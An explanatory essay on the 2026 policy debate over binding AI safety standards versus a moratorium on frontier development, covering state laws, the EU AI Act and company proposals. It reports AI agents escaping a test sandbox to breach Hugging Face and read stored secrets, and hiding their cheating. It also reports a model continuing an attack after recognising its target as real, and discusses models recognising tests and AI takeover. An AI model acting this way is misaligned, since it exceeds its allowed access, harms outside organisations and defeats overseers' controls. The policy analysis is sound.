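# Binding AI safety standards or a moratorium on AI development: the policy debate

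## What safety standards and moratoria would each require

Governments could reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through binding safety standards or a moratorium on AI development. A binding safety standard is a legal requirement on developers, enforced by penalties or by blocking a system's release. A moratorium is a legal or agreed stop to developing AI systems above a certain level, either for a fixed time, until some condition is met, or permanently. A government could adopt either policy, or both in turn. The debate is international but centres on the United States because most of the developers concerned are there.

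Both policies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running enormous quantities of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers until the output improves. Engineers measure the computing power this takes, called compute, in arithmetic operations. Drafters of AI laws often identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, because developers have to plan their compute in advance and more compute has for years tended to produce more capable models. The threshold is rough because training compute only indirectly measures what a model can do.

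Much of the concern is about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A poorly aligned system can still be highly capable, and its capability can make it harmful. The worry grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. AI systems already do part of this work. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wrote that AI models now produce most of the code at the major AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. People still choose the goals and check much of the work, and the fear is that AI systems will go on building their successors without people doing either.

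Such a loop might end in superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Legal definitions differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would count any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, the ban would cover a system no better than a capable person.

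### Other uses of the word "moratorium"

In Washington in 2025, "AI moratorium" usually meant a ban on state AI laws. Republicans in Congress had added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and a later version tied federal broadband money to a state's agreement not to enforce its AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. That moratorium would have restricted legislators rather than developers, which is nearly the reverse of a moratorium on development. Quotations from that period can therefore be misread. Quartz reported in June 2025 that Amodei had called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", but he was criticizing the ban on state laws.

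"Moratorium" can also mean a halt in building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose one. The one-year order covers new sites that draw 50 megawatts or more, and the governor's office said it would lift the ban once the state had settled its environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium* (2026). By late October more than a dozen states were considering similar halts, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch of proposed data* (2026). New Hampshire's governor supports a halt there because of data centres' energy and water use and the environmental damage they cause. A company under such an order can still train a new model on the machines it has, or build in another state.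 Digital Realty, a data centre operator, told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment elsewhere.

The two ideas overlap in one case. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal halt to AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) lists slowing AI development as an explicit purpose. But the bill would restrict construction, and would affect training only indirectly, as developers ran short of machines.

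Holding back a finished model is different from halting development. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, fearing it would be used for spam and propaganda, and reported no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release. According to The Indian Express, people who think the laboratories exaggerate worst cases now cite the episode to support their view. Meta held back its Muse model from April to September 2026, until it met the company's safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. In both cases the model already existed and the company alone decided how long to wait. OpenAI came nearer to halting development in 2026, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. But no law required that pause, and OpenAI could end it at will.

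### One model under each policy

Suppose that a developer sells one frontier model and plans a successor, which it intends to train with five times the compute.

Under a standard of the kind Amodei proposed in June 2026, the developer may begin at once. It must protect the model's weights (the trained numbers, which a thief could copy) and promptly report serious safety incidents. If the compute exceeds the threshold, a qualified outside organisation must test the successor for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government may then block or reverse the release if it judges the risk unacceptable. If it does not object, the successor goes on sale. Amodei compares this arrangement to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft.

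A moratorium that covers models of this size stops the project at the planning stage. The developer may keep selling its present model and study it freely, but it may not start the new training run. The regulator only has to decide whether the successor would exceed the permitted level, which is much easier than deciding whether it would be dangerous. The drawback is that the successor is never built, so nobody can test it or learn whether it would have been harmless.

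Safety standards can apply at different stages of a model's development. Between training and release, a developer's employees test the new model and use it for work, perhaps including the design of the next model. A standard that applies only at release does not cover this internal use, whereas a moratorium on training prevents it. Legislators could also write a standard that applies earlier, for instance by requiring evidence of adequate containment before employees give the model access to other systems, or before training starts.

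The policies also place the burden of proof differently. Under a safety standard, the burden depends on how the law is drafted. The law can require the regulator to show that a model is dangerous before intervening, or require the developer to show that it is safe before proceeding. Amodei's wording supports both approaches. In one place he would have the authorities block a model once they have determined that it presents unacceptable risks, which puts the burden on them. In another he would have them block any model that fails to meet high standards of safety, which puts more of the burden on the developer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the outside evaluator cannot block a release under OpenAI's plan, which was published eight days before Anthropic's. Under a moratorium, the burden usually falls on whoever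 wants to resume development.

These differences matter most when evidence is missing. An evaluator might find nothing alarming in the successor, but see signs in its written reasoning that it recognised the tests as tests. Its good behaviour may then be weak evidence of how it will act in ordinary use. The successor would still go on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, but if the developer has to prove safety, it would stay in the laboratory until someone devises a better test. A standard that requires developers to prove safety, using a test that none of them can yet pass, would work much like a moratorium on release.

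A safety standard requires working institutions as well as test results. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including defined thresholds and organisations to carry out assessments, does not exist yet. If legislators pass a standard and let releases continue while officials set these up, the next model may reach the public before anyone is competent to test it. Sanders and Casar would instead stop advanced development until a new federal agency is operating with its rules and review process in place.

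A moratorium needs its own default for what happens when it ends. If it runs for a fixed time, like the six months that an open letter asked for in 2023, the developer may start its training run the day after it expires, whether or not anyone has learned anything during the pause, unless the parties extend it. If it runs until a condition is met, the developer waits, possibly for a very long time. The condition in the Sanders-Casar bill is mainly institutional. An agency and its rules have to exist, but nobody has to show that alignment is solved. Once the agency opened, the imaginary successor would be subject to something like a binding standard instead of a moratorium, but the bill's separate ban on superintelligence would remain.

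### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

Until 2026 the main American laws on frontier models were transparency laws, which required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei had supported that approach, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. By June he thought the dangers had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks, he wrote, could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. A few weeks later several developers reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

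OpenAI made the first of these disclosures on 21 July. It had been measuring the hacking skill of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. The tests ran inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed. According to DW, the agents used a large amount of computing power to find a way to the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to achieve the goal of their test. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before and had recognised that an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not know which model it used.

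In a technical report that followed in August, OpenAI said the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

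The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open, and the models treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack. A newer research model also concluded that its target was real, and stopped. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi,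 Sultan and Dey) reports that Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August, again after a misconfiguration at Irregular.

All of this happened during testing, either before the developers had cleared the models for public use or with the usual safeguards switched off, so a rule that applies only at release would not have prevented it. That lends some support to restricting training itself, and MeriTalk (2026) reported that Sanders's office cited the incidents as a reason for the bill. But the cases at Anthropic and Meta came from an error in setting up a test, which an enforceable rule on test environments might well have caught. Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to carelessness, because its agents defeated a barrier the company had built deliberately. The incidents are also awkward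 for supporters of standards, because the tests that went wrong were dangerous-capability tests, and a binding standard would require more of them.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the two companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

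The resignation is weaker evidence than the size of its audience might suggest. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety. He feared that competitive pressure might later lead a company to skip steps in overseeing its models. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Even so, the resignation had a quick political effect. Within days, the heads of several rival companies were calling for slower development, which *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) described as a rare agreement.

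By the autumn there were four broad camps. Supporters of binding standards would let development continue under enforceable requirements. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues for such standards along with containment measures and independent evaluation. Supporters of a moratorium think regulation is not enough. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that frontier development needs an immediate, indefinite and international halt. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would combine elements of both through pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it so that safety work can keep up. The fourth camp wants neither policy. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC that companies did not need new regulations to engineer their products properly, and President Donald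 Trump says that a slowdown would make the United States lose its lead over China.

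## The case for binding standards based on evidence

People who favour binding standards over a moratorium may still think the dangers of AI are serious. They argue that because nobody yet understands these dangers well, legislators who set detailed requirements too early will probably guess wrong, and developers will spend their effort on the wrong precautions. They therefore think the law should first make developers disclose what they know about their models. Legislators can then use the disclosures to decide what to require, and enforce those requirements.

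In his June 2026 essay, Amodei presents this sequence as the reasoning behind Anthropic's lobbying. In 2023 and 2024 the company suspected that future models might help people build biological weapons or might act dangerously on their own, but it did not know how best to test for these dangers or reduce them. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Hayek's point is a reason to wait for better information, but waiting could let the effects become harder to manage. A duty to disclose lets a government act early without having to guess at the trade-offs.

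His evidence that early rules go wrong is in a footnote about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules that the company adopted voluntarily. He writes that when a developer commits itself to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature could rewrite a statute. The 95% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and it comes from the head of a company that the law would regulate. Still, Anthropic wrote its list with closer knowledge of its models than a legislature would have at the start.

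The argument is weaker on what legislators could have known. The broad categories of danger were familiar by 2024 and are close to the four that Amodei now wants evaluators to test for. A legislature could already have required tests for biological weapons and loss of control, and left the methods to an agency. Disclosure mostly adds detail about how large each risk is and how to measure it.

The sequence also depends on warnings arriving before serious harm does. This arguably happened with cyberattacks, because people learned what Claude Mythos Preview could do before anyone had caused a disaster with it. There may be less warning of an attack with biological weapons, and Amodei notes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in that area. He accepts that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that the rules would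 then have to be stricter. He favors preparing for that possibility now but does not think it is time to legislate for it.

### What counts as evidence

An appeal to evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing, since opponents of any rule can always ask for more research. California faced this problem in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. In his veto message, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences but wanted them "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also asked a group of scholars for a policy framework.

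*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) endorses no particular bill, but it rejects the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. For AI, the report would also count simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. This is a looser standard than in medicine, where policy often rests on randomised trials. The report defends it by arguing that the science of testing AI is still immature.

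An international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Early precautions may prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave governments unprepared if capabilities suddenly jump. Bommasani and colleagues respond by proposing laws that would produce evidence. Developers would publish information about their systems, outside researchers would have legal protection when they test models, employees could report dangers without retaliation, and a reporting system would record harmful incidents after release.

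The authors draw much of their support from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited consumers' choices and undermined stronger state policies. Energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. The authors conclude that governments should use industry's expertise but have outsiders verify its claims. They do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. In both cases, firms knew of a harm and hid it, so the cases support compulsory disclosure well. They are less useful where the developer does not understand its own model either. The authors' success stories, including building codes and seat belts, ended in binding requirements, which fits the sequence Amodei describes.

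### How far the laws and proposals bind

The existing laws and the main proposals fall into four levels. Each level in the table adds a duty to the one above it, and only the last level gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a model.

| Level | What the developer must do | Who decides if a model looks dangerous | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety procedures and test summaries, and report serious incidents | The developer | California SB 53, New York RAISE Act |
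| Audit | Pay an outsider to check that it keeps to the rules | The developer | Illinois SB 315, draft Great American AI Act |
| Mandatory test | Submit the model itself to outside testers | The developer, which must publish its response to the findings | OpenAI's blueprint |
| Veto | Satisfy an authority that the risk is acceptable, or at least give it no ground to intervene | The authority or a court | Anthropic's framework, EU AI Act |

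SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the working group's main legislative result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the law's approach very light-touch. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. It must also publish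 a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had originally set the fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York has also assigned more institutions to support its law than California has. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new oversight office, called DIGIT, and a university centre that will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. In November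 the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state may also go well beyond disclosure, as Governor Kathy Hochul is considering emergency shut-off mechanisms for models that escape control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. Deception counts only if it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Under this definition, developers might not have had to report the break-ins of summer 2026, which injured nobody, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed them. The narrow definition leaves a gap in laws meant to let governments learn,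 because near misses are among the most useful incidents to study. Anthropic (2026) proposes a slightly wider definition that would include any theft of a covered model's weights.

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law's reporting deadline and fines match New York's. The engrossed bill, which predates the final text, bars an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the audit's result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work,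 so a company could pass the audit and still produce a dangerous model.

Congress has a draft of similar strength, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026. It would require published frameworks and incident reports. It would also create a system of private verifiers, licensed by the federal government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would also preempt, or override, state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption is so broad that it would be harmful overall as written.

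OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would do this once it had the staff and expertise. It would measure the models' capabilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a new agency should take on duties gradually and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper. Ignoring a public warning from CAISI could still hurt a developer, since customers, courts and legislators would all see it, but there would be no warning if CAISI were too busy to finish the evaluation.

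OpenAI also wants the federal framework to displace state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that OpenAI described this preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as rigorous as the strongest measures it proposes, and only for the functions that Congress expressly took over.

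The European Union already has stronger powers than any American state. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish a developer for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly, order corrections, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to ComplianceHub's *EU AI Act GPAI Enforcement August 2026 Readiness*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. American developers have signed the Act's code of practice, which is voluntary and explains how to meet these duties. Unlike an aircraft, which needs a certificate before it carries passengers, a model does not need the AI Office's approval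 before release.

In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the Act's main rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the AI Office's enforcement powers.

Many governments have now chosen similar measures, but their agreement may reflect what companies were already willing to do rather than how well the measures work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

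### One release under a veto

Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests that a model could not be released until inspectors approved it. The detailed framework that Anthropic published with the essay gives legislators a range of options, some of them milder than this.

The framework would cover a developer that earns $2 billion a year from AI and has trained a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level in the state laws, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Before releasing the model, the developer would test it for the four dangers in Amodei's essay and add safeguards. On release, it would publish a system card describing the tests, the results and the model's behaviour. At least every six months, it would also publish a risk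 report on all the models it offers and any substantially riskier model it uses only in-house.

An independent evaluator then examines the developer's claims. It sees the unredacted documents, has access to the most capable models, and can question the company. If it finds that users can get past the safeguards against biological weapons by rephrasing their requests, and judges the remaining risk to be significant, it publishes that conclusion. The developer can block publication only to protect confidential information.

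A government agency reads the evaluator's review. It may act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the model as deployed, even with its safeguards.

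The last ground applies here. The agency may seek a fine, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixes the problem and, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model already on sale. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency must ask a court for these remedies, though it could impose temporary ones if a catastrophe were imminent. The developer can challenge them in an expedited review.

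In this example the model reached the public before the agency intervened, which could not happen with a new airliner. Another of Anthropic's options would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator had missed the weakness, the agency could not have blocked the model because of it, even if its own scientists had spotted it. Anthropic proposes this limit to prevent arbitrary decisions, but it makes the choice of evaluator critical. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. None of this helps if the tests are unreliable, which is a separate dispute.

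OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a model if the evaluator missed the deadline, while under Anthropic's plan a missing or rushed evaluation is itself grounds for penalties. A shortage of competent evaluators would therefore weaken the test under OpenAI's plan and could delay releases under Anthropic's.

In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to take models offline without any such procedure, citing a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) in one of them, Fable 5. According to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Talks then turned to a common technical framework for judging future jailbreaks, and the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the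 episode supports the case for standards whoever was right about the flaw. Officials who are alarmed enough will intervene even without standards, and the two sides had no agreed test to settle the argument.

### Safety documents that nobody follows

In California and New York, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Critics of disclosure laws object that a company can write one safety document for the regulator and follow another in practice, but both states make that illegal.

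Enforcement is difficult because violations must be detected and penalties must be large enough to matter. California protects employees who report violations, with special protections for those whose job is to manage the most serious risks. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading ones. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, which would make it harder for companies to treat fines for deliberate evasion as a business expense.

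Illinois's law addresses the problem of detecting a second, unpublished rulebook. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk towards requiring them to show that the processes work as intended. An auditor who can read internal records is much more likely to notice a second rulebook than a member of the public who reads the company's website.

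Even a perfect audit can only show whether a developer followed its own framework. The state laws list the subjects that a framework must cover, but each developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. It can publish a weak framework and follow it, or loosen a strong one if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company under commercial pressure has little need for a secret document when it can lawfully amend the public one. Publication lets outsiders see the change and object, but to stop the model, someone has to judge the risk itself. Anthropic's evaluators would do that, and the EU's AI Office can already test a model directly. The objection is therefore strong against disclosure laws, but weaker against a regime with independent testing and a veto.

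### Whether the law can keep up

The other common objection is that legislation is slower than the technology. Amodei largely agrees. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind AI's progress. California moved quickly by legislative standards, but about 15 months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. Five months later, Amodei, whose company had helped to pass SB 53, wrote that transparency was no longer enough. The audits Illinois requires begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law.

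Evidence can change even faster. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. They wrote that, in those three months, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons and that developers might lose control of their systems.

Supporters of standards answer that a statute can set a lasting duty and let someone else revise the details. The state laws do this by having developers write the frameworks. A company can therefore add a newly discovered danger to its framework without waiting for a legislature, but it can also loosen the framework in the same way.

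Legislators can instead give an agency a role in revising the rules. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's oversight office can impose further reporting and publication duties itself. Anthropic proposes that a federal agency review at least annually which developers the rules cover, and suggests that capability thresholds may have to replace compute thresholds, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

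Delegation works only if the agency has the skill and authority to keep revising its rules. To rewrite them in weeks, it also needs wide discretion, which gives companies and politicians more to influence. Anthropic's wish for regular revision is therefore in tension with its wish for fixed grounds and judicial review. Where the agency lacks that authority, changes go back through the legislature, and even a postponement can be slow. The Digital Omnibus took more than seven months from the Commission's proposal to final adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

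A moratorium would have to pass through the same slow legislatures, but once in force it would need updating less often, because developers would have stopped training more capable models.

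## The case for a moratorium

Regulators can only require safety measures that somebody knows how to carry out, and supporters of a moratorium believe that nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much more capable than today's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this argument and present a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years.

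The argument for a moratorium has three premises: the worst outcome would be irreversible, nobody knows how to align systems far more capable than present ones, and a single failed safety test of such a system could leave nobody able to run a better one. Advocates conclude that governments should stop development until someone has shown how to do it safely.

### Why one failure could be final

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive most of the dangers they list, including wars, mass unemployment and biological attacks. They make an exception for an AI system that permanently takes control away from people, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing some other aim. Several prominent figures put the chance of a disaster on roughly this scale at 10% or more. Bengio said 20% in 2023, and Amodei has said 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of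 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperforms people at every task.

These figures are opinions, as critics point out. There are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and 62% of the survey's respondents gave a probability below 10%. If guesses were enough, a government could ban almost any powerful technology. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people, for instance in the nuclear industry. This is a fair point about how much risk societies accept. But nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. The premise is therefore well supported on the size of the loss but not on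 its probability. A true chance of 1% would still support a halt, but the case would be much weaker at one in a million.

The second premise rests on how developers make models. A model consists of hundreds of billions of trained numbers, and nobody can read them to learn why it made a particular choice, or rewrite them by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point to faults that developers have tried and failed to remove. Users can still trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and models sometimes lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks. The Hugging Face break-in is a more recent and more worrying example. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating what their supervisors had asked. Clearer instructions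 would not have helped, because the agents understood the ones they had and disregarded them.

Some researchers hope that AI systems will solve the alignment problem. Anthropic has made automated alignment research a priority, and a system that can write most of a laboratory's code might also find ways to align its successor. Scher and colleagues reply that this plan works only if the first systems able to do the research are already aligned, or if people can get useful work out of misaligned ones. A weak system may not solve the problem quickly, and a stronger one is more dangerous to rely on. They accept that the plan might succeed if companies became far more cautious than they are now. Their argument shows that the plan is risky, but not that it would fail.

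Supporters of standards disagree with them mainly about the third premise. Engineers usually learn from failure. Investigators study a crashed aeroplane, and the next design is safer. On this view, the break-ins of summer 2026 were useful because they did limited damage and the companies could change their tests afterwards. Scher and colleagues think this method stops working at some level of capability. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so powerful that people could not recover from a mistake. Such a system might also pass its tests because it recognised them as tests.

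Whether people can respond to warnings in time depends largely on how suddenly capabilities grow. If they grow gradually, people should see serious but survivable accidents before a fatal one, and have time to respond. If AI systems take over AI research, Scher and colleagues think they might far surpass human ability within months or a few years, and the warnings could come too close together to be much use. The time to respond also depends on how fast developers notice trouble. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

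### Why stop before anyone can show safety

Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because developers cannot demonstrate the safety of a system that the law forbids them to build, so a moratorium that lasts until they do might never end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that researchers could meet without building such a system. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving problems in their field, and experts would need to agree that the methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to develop the technology cautiously.

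This answers the objection only in part. Methods that work on existing models might still fail on a much more capable one, so somebody would eventually have to take the risk the moratorium was meant to avoid. By then, though, they would know more, and governments rather than competing companies would decide when to take it.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to wait until the danger is clearer before stopping AI development. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability, so developers might pass the safe stopping point without noticing. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Meanwhile, AI chips spread to more places, and states may build secret facilities.

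The argument supports a worldwide halt much better than a national one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. Verifying such an agreement is a separate problem.

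Supporters of a moratorium also disagree about how long it should last. Krueger wants an indefinite halt, which leaves open the possibility of resuming. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to pause training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would prepare for one lasting decades. They argue that leaders could end a long halt early if alignment proved easier than expected.

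### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

The first widely noticed demand for a moratorium came in March 2023, when more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes this request in its findings. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not agree to the pause quickly.

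No major developer stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk went on to found an AI company, xAI. The letter's threshold was also impractical because it was based on a product, GPT-4, rather than a quantity. A developer cannot know for certain whether a model will be more powerful than GPT-4 until it has trained it.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, published a much shorter Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

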